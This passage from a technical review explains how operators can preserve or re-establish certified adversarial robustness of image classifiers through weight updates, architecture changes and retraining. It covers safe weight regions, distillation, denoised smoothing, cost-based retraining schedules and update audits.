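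Tighter methods exist. Krukowski and colleagues adapt two kinds of arithmetic that track how values depend on one another. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear bounds of the CROWN verifier to networks whose weights are ranges.

Joint proofs for weights and inputs have also worked on moderately large networks. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, analysed simultaneous changes to both and designed training penalties against them. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed certificates for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. Their verifier passes boxes of weights and a ball of inputs through the network together. It worked on a traffic-sign network with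 471,000 parameters at an l-infinity distance of 2/255, but only with adversarial training. A robustness-preserving region would need the same kind of check, but neither study used it to restrict an update.

### Stored proofs as a guide to retraining

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, do preserve robustness to perturbations, but without proving a region in advance. Their method stores the range that the verifier proved for each neuron and uses these ranges in three ways:

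- It samples a few inputs from each certified ball, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data.
- It penalises the network during training when neurons leave their stored ranges.
- After each pass over the data, it checks the old proofs, runs the verifier again on any that fail, and tries to repair the network if the verifier fails too.

The repair shifts a neuron's bias. Suppose a neuron's stored range is [0, 1] and the sum of its weighted inputs now ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. Any bias between −0.2 and 0.1 keeps the neuron in range, and the method picks the midpoint, −0.05. If the sum's range is wider than the stored range, no bias works, and the method tries to widen the stored range without breaking the rest of the proof.

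Pham and Sun trained networks on half the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified 25 inputs for each, then added neurons and retrained on the other half. The required l-infinity radius was 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 radius is about a quarter of one intensity step.

| Retraining method | MNIST: certificates kept | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: certificates kept | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
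|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 25 | 46.9% | 0 of 25 | 37.0% |
| Ordinary, with samples from the certified balls | 25 | 75.3% | 25 | 29.6% |
| Full method | 25 | 74.7% | 25 | 33.0% |
| Ordinary, with 20% of the old data | 23 | 93.0% | 4 | 46.8% |
| Full method, with 20% of the old data | 25 | 93.2% | 25 | 39.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the samples. Ten per certified input were enough to keep all 50 certificates, and only one of the 45 networks needed the repair step. Training took slightly longer, going from 7 minutes 26 seconds to 7 minutes 57 seconds for CIFAR-10. Adding such samples is therefore worth trying before any ordinary update, provided the operator runs the verifier afterwards.

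A model can keep a few certificates and still perform badly on other inputs. In a longer test, Pham and Sun retrained an MNIST network four times, adding two digits each time and keeping no old data. All 25 certificates survived, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2%. The certified inputs were all images of the digits 0 and 1, and the network's accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 was 0%. Keeping 20% of the old data raised overall accuracy to 89.5%.

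The full method sacrificed more accuracy on CIFAR-10. After the same number of updates with old data, it kept all 25 certificates but had an accuracy of 33.8%, while ordinary retraining kept 8 and reached 45.8%. There is also no guarantee in advance that the repair will succeed. If it fails, Pham and Sun advise training a new model from scratch.

### Cryptographic proofs that an update is limited

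An operator who cannot see a supplier's weights cannot clip them. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose a way to check a limit on the update without seeing the weights. The supplier publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the new weights without revealing them. The supplier also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden weights obey an agreed limit and reveals nothing else about them. The system supports three kinds of limit:

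- The norm limit restricts the overall size of the change, measured as an l2 distance.
- The rank limit restricts the change to a simple pattern, such as the one produced by LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix.
- The sparsity limit restricts how many weights can change.

To prove that an update is sparse, the supplier first commits to a hidden list of changes. The verifier then picks a random number for every weight. The supplier multiplies each actual change by its weight's number and adds up the results, then does the same for the listed changes. If any change is missing from the list, the two totals will almost certainly differ. The supplier proves that they match without revealing the list.

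Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned with LoRA. Producing the proof took 6.2 minutes and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The proof was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight changes. In separate tests, the prototype rejected all 500 updates that broke a rank limit and all 500 that broke a sparsity limit. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these figures only indicate what a finished system might achieve.

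The norm check needs more work before anyone relies on it. It gives every weight change a random sign, adds the changes up, repeats this 40 times and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that it rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the permitted norm. But with their stated settings, the threshold is 4.4 times the permitted norm, while each total for such an update has a standard deviation of only 1.5 times that norm. All 40 totals would therefore usually fall below the threshold, and the check as described would reject only about one such update in eight. The soundness proof has a related error, because it uses an upper limit on the chance of a large total as a lower limit.

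Even a sound proof of this kind limits only the weights, not the model's behaviour. In the linear example, changing the weights from (2, −1) to (2, −1.6) meets the strictest useful sparsity limit because it alters only one weight, but the model loses the required robustness. A slightly smaller change, to (2, −0.5), makes the model more robust.

Limiting the norm of a weight update can still preserve a certificate if the operator knows how strongly the outputs depend on the weights. In the linear example, the longest input within the required radius has length 1.66, so a weight change of norm ε moves the score by at most 1.66ε. The certified margin is 0.3, so by the margin rule any change with a norm below 0.18 keeps the certificate. For a deep network, a valid bound on this dependence may be so large that the permitted update is too small to be useful. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that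 such bounds can be conservative and recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

Norm limits could also keep updates inside a safe region. If every side of a safe box is at least ε from the current weights, any update with a norm of at most ε stays inside. A supplier could then prove compliance without revealing the weights. The narrowest side would determine ε, so the limit should be set separately for each layer.

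### Updates that a region rules out

The best weights for the new data may lie outside the region. In the one-weight example, unrestricted retraining would give a weight of 1.1, but the region keeps it at 1.25, so the output at x = 1 is 0.15 higher than the best fit to the new data. In a real network, many weights at their limits and poor accuracy on the new data suggest that the region is too small. The operator can then relax the requirement, compute a new region with stored data, or train without restrictions and certify the result again.

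Some updates are meant to change the behaviour that the region protects. If a security company reclassifies a kind of software as malicious, a region built on the old labels could make the detector keep giving answers that are now wrong. The operator has to remove examples of that software from the requirement and recompute the region before retraining.

The restriction is tighter in deeper networks. A small range in an early layer widens through every later layer, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the search to leave the early layers of deep networks almost frozen. Safe regions are therefore most promising for frequent, small updates to the last layers, where one proof can cover many updates. Networks with batch normalisation also need their normalisation averages frozen. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided such networks because they could not bound how the averages would change.

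A box also applies to only one architecture. It consists of a lower and an upper limit for each existing weight, so the limits cannot carry over to a network with a different design. Pham and Sun could still add neurons because the new ones take input from the old ones but never feed back into them, which leaves the old neurons' ranges intact.

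## Carrying robustness over to a new architecture

Saved trees, templates and safe regions describe the parts of one network, so they can't be reused once the layers change, even if the new network computes the same function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so a network with those two ReLUs can compute the same function as a network with a single linear layer. Every certificate for the first network then also holds for the second, but a saved case in which the first ReLU is on has no counterpart in the linear network.

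The margin rule and the disparity argument still apply in principle, but two separately trained networks would probably differ too much for either to save any work.

The operator can still keep the old model's behaviour by training the new network to imitate it, or keep a defence that operates outside the classifier. Both reduce the training needed for a robust replacement, but the new system needs its own certificates.

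### Matching the old model on noisy images

Knowledge distillation trains a new model, the student, to match the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In 2022, Vaishnavi and colleagues adapted it to smoothed classifiers in a method called Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT). Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Run the teacher and the student on the same noisy images.
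3. Measure the distance between the class probabilities that the two networks give.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that distance.

This raises the student's certified radius because the radius depends on how often the network labels noisy copies correctly. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class an average probability of 0.90 over the noisy copies of an image, and the student's average is at most 0.02 lower. The student mislabels a copy only if it gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 or less. Since its average is at least 0.88, that can happen on at most 24% of the copies. The student therefore labels at least 76% of them correctly, which is enough for a certified radius of 0.71σ.

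The argument doesn't depend on the student's layers or on how the teacher became robust. But training brings the student's outputs close to the teacher's only on the training images, so the operator still has to sample the student's votes on each test input to certify it.

The loss doesn't use the correct labels either, so an operator could train the student on recent unlabelled inputs. But the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes, including any answers that a new labelling rule has made wrong.

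### Three replacements on CIFAR-10

Vaishnavi and colleagues used SmoothMix, one of the slow training methods for smoothing, to train a ResNet110 teacher with σ = 0.25. They then trained three newer architectures in three ways. The table gives certified accuracy in percent and training time on one graphics processor. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

| Architecture and training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Hours |
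|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, Gaussian noise only | 79.71 | 66.06 | 48.67 | 31.09 | 4.55 |
| ResNeXt, SmoothMix | 75.98 | 65.40 | 53.78 | 41.03 | 45.21 |
| ResNeXt, CRT | 77.57 | 69.00 | 58.31 | 47.16 | 4.80 |
| DLA, Gaussian noise only | 81.30 | 69.53 | 54.48 | 37.81 | 3.08 |
| DLA, SmoothMix | 77.72 | 68.53 | 57.69 | 45.56 | 35.60 |
| DLA, CRT | 77.31 | 68.91 | 58.26 | 46.34 | 3.46 |
| RegNetX, Gaussian noise only | 80.53 | 67.05 | 50.32 | 32.72 | 3.05 |
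| RegNetX, SmoothMix | 76.48 | 66.79 | 56.36 | 44.47 | 15.39 |
| RegNetX, CRT | 77.89 | 69.57 | 59.36 | 47.28 | 3.44 |

The three CRT students took 11.70 hours in total to train, compared with 96.21 hours for SmoothMix, and were at least as robust. Training the teacher took another 18.98 hours, which brings the totals to 30.68 and 115.19 hours if added to both.

An operator who already has a robust model in service can use it as the teacher and doesn't have to train another. If the operator has no robust model, CRT may not be worthwhile for a single replacement. For RegNetX alone, training the teacher and student takes 22.42 hours, while SmoothMix takes 15.39. A smaller teacher reduces the training time. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet20 with SmoothMix and used it to teach a ResNet110, which took 10.07 hours in all instead of 18.98. The ResNet110's certified accuracy at radius 0.5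 was 56.30%, compared with 57.42% for direct training.

The eightfold average speedup is relative to SmoothMix. Training on Gaussian noise alone is slightly faster than CRT, needs no teacher and gives higher ordinary accuracy. Its certified accuracy is nearly as high as CRT's at radius 0.25 but 9 to 16 percentage points lower at 0.75. If the application only requires a radius of 0.25, there is little reason to use CRT.

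Penalizing inconsistent predictions on two noisy copies of each image also works without a teacher. With this penalty, the three architectures reached 55.46% to 57.36% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 1 to 3 points below CRT. Training this way takes roughly twice as many passes through the network as training on noise alone, so CRT's advantage over the best low-compute alternative is much smaller than eightfold.

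A CRT student can also teach the next model. The original teacher taught ResNeXt, which taught DLA, which taught RegNetX. The students' certified accuracies at radius 0.5 were 58.31%, 60.01% and 58.69% respectively, all above the original teacher's 57.42%. An operator may therefore need the slow training only once. However, every student learned from the same CIFAR-10 training images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the data drift between replacements.

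By the earlier estimate of 28 hours per test set, certifying a single student now takes more than twice as long as training all three. CRT trains the student to agree with the teacher on noisy images, so the teacher's stored votes might be more useful for the student than for an unrelated network, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Students that stop at the teacher's level

On ImageNet, CRT students were about as robust as their teachers but clearly less robust than the same networks trained directly. Vaishnavi and colleagues report only the average certified radius (ACR) for these tests. The tests used σ = 0.5 and, for the ResNet18 teachers, 500 images.

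| Teacher | Teacher's ACR | Student | Student's ACR | Same network trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SmoothAdv | 0.684 | ResNet50 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| ResNet18, MACER | 0.574 | ResNet50 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| ResNet18, SmoothMix | 0.653 | ResNet50 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| ResNet50, SmoothMix | 0.799 | RegNetX-4.0G | 0.788 | 0.877 |

Operators usually change architecture because the new one is better, but here CRT's ACR was 10% to 17% lower than the new one could reach. This problem could easily go unnoticed in the CIFAR-10 tests, because the four architectures perform similarly there when trained directly.

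CRT also needs a teacher that performs well under smoothing. A ResNeXt network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method for deterministic certificates, had an ACR of only 0.064 as a smoothed classifier, and its student reached 0.065. Vaishnavi and colleagues explain that this kind of training requires the network to be right on every input in the ball, whereas smoothing only requires it to be right on most noisy copies of an input.

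The evidence for transformers is limited. A vision transformer taught by the SmoothMix ResNet110 had an ACR of 0.653 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.515 when trained directly with SmoothMix. At σ = 0.25, both training methods gave an ACR of 0.415. The transformer was less robust than its convolutional teacher at every noise level. All these tests used CIFAR-10, and the full set of CRT experiments covers only images and l2 distances.

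### Teachers for deterministic certificates

Before CRT, researchers had used distillation to transfer resistance to attacks from a teacher model to a student. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student can inherit much of its teacher's robustness even when trained only on unaltered images. Their method also attacks the student during training and trains it to give the same answer for the altered image as the teacher gives for the original.

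Training a student model on unaltered images alone is an unreliable way to transfer robustness. In Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, students trained this way had 30.72% accuracy under attack at an l-infinity distance of 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41%, and 0.52% at 8/255, compared with 42.48%. Students trained on attacked images reached 73.62% and 41.64% at the same distances.

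A student network can match its teacher's output at a point and still be less robust there. Suppose the teacher computes the score 2x, the student computes 5x − 3, and both answer "yes" if the score is positive. At x = 1, both scores are 2. The teacher's answer stays "yes" until x falls to 0, but the student's changes at 0.6, so the radius shrinks from 1 to 0.4. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proposes matching the slopes as well as the outputs. It proves that a student that does this perfectly is at least as robust as its teacher, provided that the certified area lies within a region where the networks are linear. Real students don't match perfectly, so they still need a verifier.

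Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, so two methods from 2026 use one as a teacher only to improve the student's accuracy, and rely on interval bounds to make the student verifiable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, matches the values that enter the last layer. During training it compares the teacher's values on the unaltered image with a range of student values, which combines the result of an attack with interval bounds. AD-CERT, the method by Melis and colleagues, matches class probabilities. Its loss is

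(1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher + α × interval-bound loss,

where the mismatch compares the teacher's probabilities on the original image with the student's on an attacked copy. The weight α was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Ordinary labels always reward a larger lead for the correct class, but a teacher sets a finite target. If it gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother.

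The paper also proves a version of the margin rule that compares the student's scores on an attacked image with the teacher's scores on the original. But an attack tests only one point in the ball, so this condition cannot replace a certificate.

In the next table, the number before each arrow is for the same training method without a teacher, and the number after it is for CC-Dist. Training times include the teacher. De Palma estimated the verification times from the first 500 images.

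| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training hours | Verification hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 63.51% → 64.43% | 4.4 → 5.1 | 20 → 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 34.89% → 35.05% | 4.4 → 5.2 | 1.7 → 3.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 26.45% → 27.61% | 15 → 25 | 45 → 77 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 13.56% → 14.12% | 86 → 120 | 217 → 336 |

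Certified accuracy improved slightly, and the gain at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. Ordinary accuracy improved more. Verification took 55% to 75% longer, which in most cases added more hours than training the teacher did.

AD-CERT certified 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more images than CC-Dist did in its published results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but its ordinary accuracy was 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Training with AD-CERT needs only one extra forward pass per batch, plus the teacher. When Melis and colleagues trained models with both methods, using the same software and teachers, AD-CERT's lead in certified images at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points. However, CC-Dist certified only 59.80% of images in that comparison, against 64.60% in De Palma's own test, so the choice of teacher and settings probably explains much of AD-CERT's larger lead.

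Careful tuning without a teacher can do about as well as training with one. The MTL-IBP networks from the search by Kaulen and colleagues came within half a percentage point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, their network's certified accuracy was 2.5 points higher, but finding that network took a far longer search.

The main results of both methods also come from teachers with the same architecture as the student, so they don't show that a student can learn from a teacher with a different architecture. De Palma tried a PreActResNet18 teacher for a seven-layer student on TinyImageNet. This teacher was more accurate and more resistant to attacks than the seven-layer teacher, but its student certified 26.09% of images, compared with 27.40% for the other student. The PreActResNet18 had less training, so the test is preliminary. For now, training a fresh teacher in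 the new architecture is safer, which took De Palma 37 minutes on CIFAR-10 and almost ten hours on TinyImageNet.

The old verifier may not support the new network either. De Palma's branch-and-bound tool couldn't handle PreActResNet18, so the network's certificates came from fast bounds alone. When trained with distillation, the network was certified on 53.63% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, about 11 percentage points fewer than the seven-layer network certified with branch and bound. The weaker verifier may account for part of that difference.

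### What each design leaves to redo

Some designs avoid certified retraining of the classifier, and others make certification take very little computation. The table compares them with the two kinds of distillation. Here, "prediction" means an answer without a certificate.

| Design | To redo after a change of architecture | One prediction | One certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT student with smoothing | Train the student; sample all votes again | About 100 runs | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
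| Distilled student with branch and bound | Train a teacher and a student; verify every input again | One run | Under a second to the time limit |
| Denoiser and ordinary classifier | Sample all votes again; fine-tuning is optional | About 100 runs of both models | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of both models |
| Frozen classifier with an adapter | Train a new adapter; sample all votes again | About 100 runs | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
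| Lipschitz-bounded network | Train the new network; recompute its layer bounds | One run | The same run |

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so smoothing it directly certifies very little robustness. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoising network in front of it. The smoothing certificate then covers the two models together.

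A separate denoiser was trained for each noise level. The simplest kind learns to restore the original pixels and needs neither labels nor a classifier. Another kind learns to restore images so that the classifier gives them the same labels as the originals. It leaves strange artefacts in the restored images, but more images can be certified with it than with the simplest kind.

The second kind of denoiser depends on a particular classifier. Salman and colleagues tested whether it still works in front of a different classifier by tuning denoisers on other networks. The table gives certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5.

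| Data set and classifier | No denoiser | Denoiser tuned on other networks | Denoiser tuned on this network | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |

An operator who changed the classifier but kept the old denoiser would lose about two points on ImageNet. The loss would be much larger on CIFAR-10, so the operator should retune the denoiser there.

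A denoiser can also protect a classifier whose weights the operator cannot see. Salman and colleagues applied theirs to image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. They chose 100 copies to save money, since every copy is a query to the service. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, or 0.375 for their σ of 0.25. Certifying 100 photographs with 10,000 copies each would take a million queries, and the operator would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

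Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, showed that a ready-made diffusion model can serve as the denoiser, because it has already learned to remove noise at many strengths. At each step of its schedule, it expects an image multiplied by √a plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − a), where a depends on the step. To handle smoothing noise of level σ, the operator picks the step for which

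σ² = (1 − a)/a

and multiplies the noisy image by √a. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.89. One model therefore covers every noise level.

A diffusion model usually takes hundreds of denoising steps to generate an image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that computation grows with the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues instead take the model's best estimate of the clean image after a single step, which is faster and also makes classifiers more accurate on the results. They suggest that further steps lose information about the original image because each adds new noise.

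Combining an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, the combination reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. The classifier was trained on extra data, so the gain at small radii may not come entirely from the design. Smoothing also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 88.6% for the classifier alone to 82.8% for the smoothed system.

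When the classifier changes, the operator keeps the diffusion model and trains nothing, but has to sample every vote again. At the speed Carlini and colleagues measured on an A100, this takes about two weeks for the CIFAR-10 test set. Storing the denoised copies would avoid running the denoiser again, but would take about 300 MB per image.

Certification is slower on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image with a batch size of 32. If this is the time for a whole batch, certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 8 minutes. If it is the time for each copy, certification takes more than four hours.

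Later work has brought back some training, because denoised images differ from the ones the classifier learned from. Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 to 3.4 points by fine-tuning the classifier. The denoiser can also add content that was not in the original image. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, uses the classifier's confidence to identify such images and fine-tunes only on the others. This gave the best results among denoised smoothing methods at every l2 radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The operator has to repeat the fine-tuning for each new classifier or accept a lower certified accuracy.

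One denoiser can also serve several tasks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) puts a diffusion model in front of a general-purpose vision model whose features feed a separate output layer for each task. Replacing one of these layers leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but every task depends on the denoiser, so replacing it invalidates all their certificates.

### Adapters inside a frozen classifier

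An adapter is a small trainable module added to a network whose other weights stay fixed. A certifying adapter is trained on noisy images so that smoothing works on the combined network, which removes the need to run a large denoiser on every noisy copy of the input.

However, an adapter works on the internal values of one network. If the new architecture has different layers, the old adapter may not fit, and even if the sizes match, the values will represent something else. The operator therefore has to train a new adapter after each change of architecture. A denoiser avoids this because its input and output are ordinary images, which any classifier can process. Adapters are better suited to a stable base network, for example to add another noise level or serve a customer who needs a larger radius.

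### Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds

Lipschitz-bounded networks need new training after a change of architecture, but certifying them again takes almost no time.

Lipschitz-bounded networks should also work well as students in distillation. An ordinary student can match its teacher on an unaltered image and still change its answer nearby, as the network with the score 5x − 3 did. If the student's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, closely matching the teacher's scores on the unaltered image is enough to preserve much of the certified radius. Suppose the teacher's constant is also at most 1 and its lead is 0.34, which certifies an l2 radius of 0.24. If every student score is within 0.05 of the teacher's, the student's lead is at least 0.24 and its radius at least 0.17. De Palma proposes distillation for Lipschitz-bounded networks as future work.

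Their certified accuracy depends heavily on the task. For l-infinity distances, the specialised SortNet beats the distilled networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.94% of images and has an ordinary accuracy of 67.72%, compared with 65.08% and 79.21% for AD-CERT. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, SortNet certifies 9.54%, while CC-Dist certifies 13.96% and has almost twice the ordinary accuracy.

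A Lipschitz certificate also requires the new architecture to consist of layers with known bounds. An operator adopting the latest transformer can put a diffusion model in front of it the same day, but would have to redesign its attention layers to get a Lipschitz certificate.

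## Choosing when and how to update on a budget

Some updates need no new proof, many need only part of one, and a few need certified training from scratch. An operator can often tell which kind an update is by working out what has changed and testing a few hundred images before starting a long run.

### A procedure for one update

1. Identify the change. Compare the weights, architecture, number format and normalisation averages with those of the last certified version. If only the incoming data have changed, the first thing to get is a fresh labelled sample.
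2. Run a quick check. Attack the new model on images that the old model was certified on, then certify 500 random test images and compare the two models image by image.
3. Take the least expensive route in the table whose condition holds.
4. If certified accuracy is still too low, go back to full certified training and certify the result from scratch.

| Change | Condition | Route |
|---|---|---|
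| Hardware or compiler | Proved margins exceed the rounding error | Keep the certificates |
| Small change in weights | The margin rule holds, or the weights stay in a region proved safe for robustness | Keep the certificates |
| New last layers | Earlier layers are frozen | Reuse stored bounds or embeddings |
| Quantization or light pruning, branch and bound | The old run saved its trees | Start from the old trees |
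| Quantization or light pruning, smoothing | About 1% of noisy copies or fewer change label | Reuse the old votes, or stop sampling early if only one radius matters |
| Full retraining | The old settings still work | Repeat certified training with them, then certify from scratch |
| New architecture | A suitable robust teacher exists | Train the new network to imitate it, then certify from scratch |
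| Anything else | None | Search for new settings, train and certify from scratch |

The image-by-image comparison in step 2 needs only a small sample. If 3% of images start or stop counting toward certified accuracy, checking the same 500 images before and after the update estimates the overall change to within about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about six for two separate samples of 500. The check takes a twentieth of the time of a full run, or less than four hours for the network that took Melis and colleagues 73 hours to certify. It also produces a first list of images that lose their certificates, which is worth reading even when the average improves, as it did in some of the replacements Angioni and colleagues tested.

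### Weighing a stale model against a new one

The best time to retrain depends on how fast the old model gets worse and what an update costs. Suppose that drift costs g dollars a day more for every day since training, and that each update costs C dollars. With T days between updates, the average daily cost is

C/T + gT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2C/g). If g is $10 and an update costs $500, the best interval is 10 days. If certification raises the cost of an update to $2,000, the best interval becomes 20 days. Four times the cost doubles the interval.

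Real drift is less regular, so the operator has to estimate staleness from data. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) do this by counting a model's errors on recent labelled data, giving more weight to data that resemble the inputs users send, and subtracting the same weighted count for the model's training data. If customers only ask a house-price model about mansions, a shift in the price of studio flats is therefore no reason to retrain it. The operator states the cost of retraining in the same units. Someone who would accept 30 wrong answers to save one second of computing would count a five-second training run as 150 wrong answers.

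The CARA method retrains a model when its staleness passes a threshold tuned on past data. On Australian electricity prices, CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, and its total cost was 8% above that of the best possible schedule. A standard drift detector, which ignores the cost of retraining, retrained 20 times, and its total cost was 286% above the best schedule's. On one synthetic data set, the best fixed interval between retrainings rose from 2 batches of data to 10 as the cost of retraining increased. The rise was probably that large because the labels in this data set flip every ten batches.

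In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) define α as the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. On electricity prices, a schedule chosen with full knowledge of the future included 5.6 retrainings on average at α = 0.1 and reached 83% accuracy. At α = 0.9 it included none, and accuracy was 66%. They name extensive validation as one reason for a high α, and certification is an expensive form of validation.

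They also prove a limit that an operator can work out in advance. Over T periods, the best schedule retrains at most

T − √(α/L)

times, where L is the most that training on one period's newer data can change the error rate. Take twelve monthly periods and an L of half a percentage point. At α = 0.1 the limit is seven retrainings. At α = 0.9 it is below zero, so retraining never pays.

Neither study deals with certificates. An operator who needs them should count lost certified accuracy as staleness too.

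### Auditing accuracy on live inputs

A new model can do well on stored test images and still be worse than the old one on current traffic. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes an audit called DISCERN that detects this with few labels. Where the two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.6% of inputs, the new model can be at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate.

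The audit runs both models on live inputs. If an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is below the operator's tolerance, the update passes without labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The update passes once the upper bound on the accuracy loss is below the tolerance, and the audit raises an alarm once the lower bound is above zero. The operator can check the bounds as often as they like without invalidating them.

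Suppose the models disagree on 300 of 10,000 inputs. The old model is right on 120 of these, the new one on 100, and neither on the other 80. The new model therefore gets 20 fewer inputs right, a drop of 0.2 percentage points, and labelling the 9,700 inputs on which they agree would not change that figure. For a disagreement rate ρ and a tolerance ε, the number of labels grows as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for an audit that ignores whether the models agree. At a disagreement rate of 5%, that is about a twentieth as many labels.

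Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 audits on 785 updates, including fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed too often for that, the audit needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling treated all inputs alike. The audit raised an alarm in 651 of 660 tests where the update had lost at least two points, and in none of the 2,406 where it had lost nothing. Quantization was almost always harmless in these tests, but halving the rank of the weight matrices, another form of compression, caused a median loss of 14 points.

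The audit's result is biased if operators choose which disagreements to label after learning how the cases turned out, for example by labeling the ones customers complained about. Under sudden bursts of drift, the bounds missed the true running average in 15.9% of tests. Restarting the audit every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of these shorter windows. The verdict is an average, so it can hide a loss in a group of inputs that nobody tracked separately.

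### Agreement on clean inputs says nothing about the radius

DISCERN compares answers on the inputs that arrive, not on the altered inputs around them. It would therefore miss the harmful update to the linear classifier, because that update shrank the radius at (1, 0.5) without changing the answer there.

The effect can be very large in real networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Two such networks can disagree on at most about 1% of inputs, so any of them should pass a DISCERN audit with a two-point tolerance as a replacement for any other, without any labels. However, at an l-infinity distance of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard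 deviation of 28.9 points.

These networks had ordinary training, and Le and Cao checked only 100 images on each. Certified training probably narrows the spread. Training several copies and keeping the most robust one is unreliable, because its advantage may not carry over to other images. On MNIST, the networks that did best on one half of the images also did best on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97, but on photographs of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

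The disagreement argument can be extended to certified accuracy, although Balachandran does not test this. A prediction counts as correct only if its label is right and certified at the required radius. If the two models predict the same label for an input, and either both or neither of the predictions are certified, the models score the same on it. Only the remaining inputs need true labels, but the operator must run certification for both models on every sampled input. With early stopping at 1.2 seconds per image, this would take a little over three hours for 5,000 live inputs.

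### Small losses that add up

A test that allows each update to lose up to one percentage point would pass twelve updates that each lose half a point, for a total loss of six points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem, which it calls bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can end with a poor one.

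In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures fall well below their starting values. In another simulation, comparing each version only with the first also worked badly, because a model that had improved could lose its gains and still beat the original. The policies that controlled the decline required each version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

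Their error guarantees assume that the data do not drift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this assumption is unlikely to hold over long periods.

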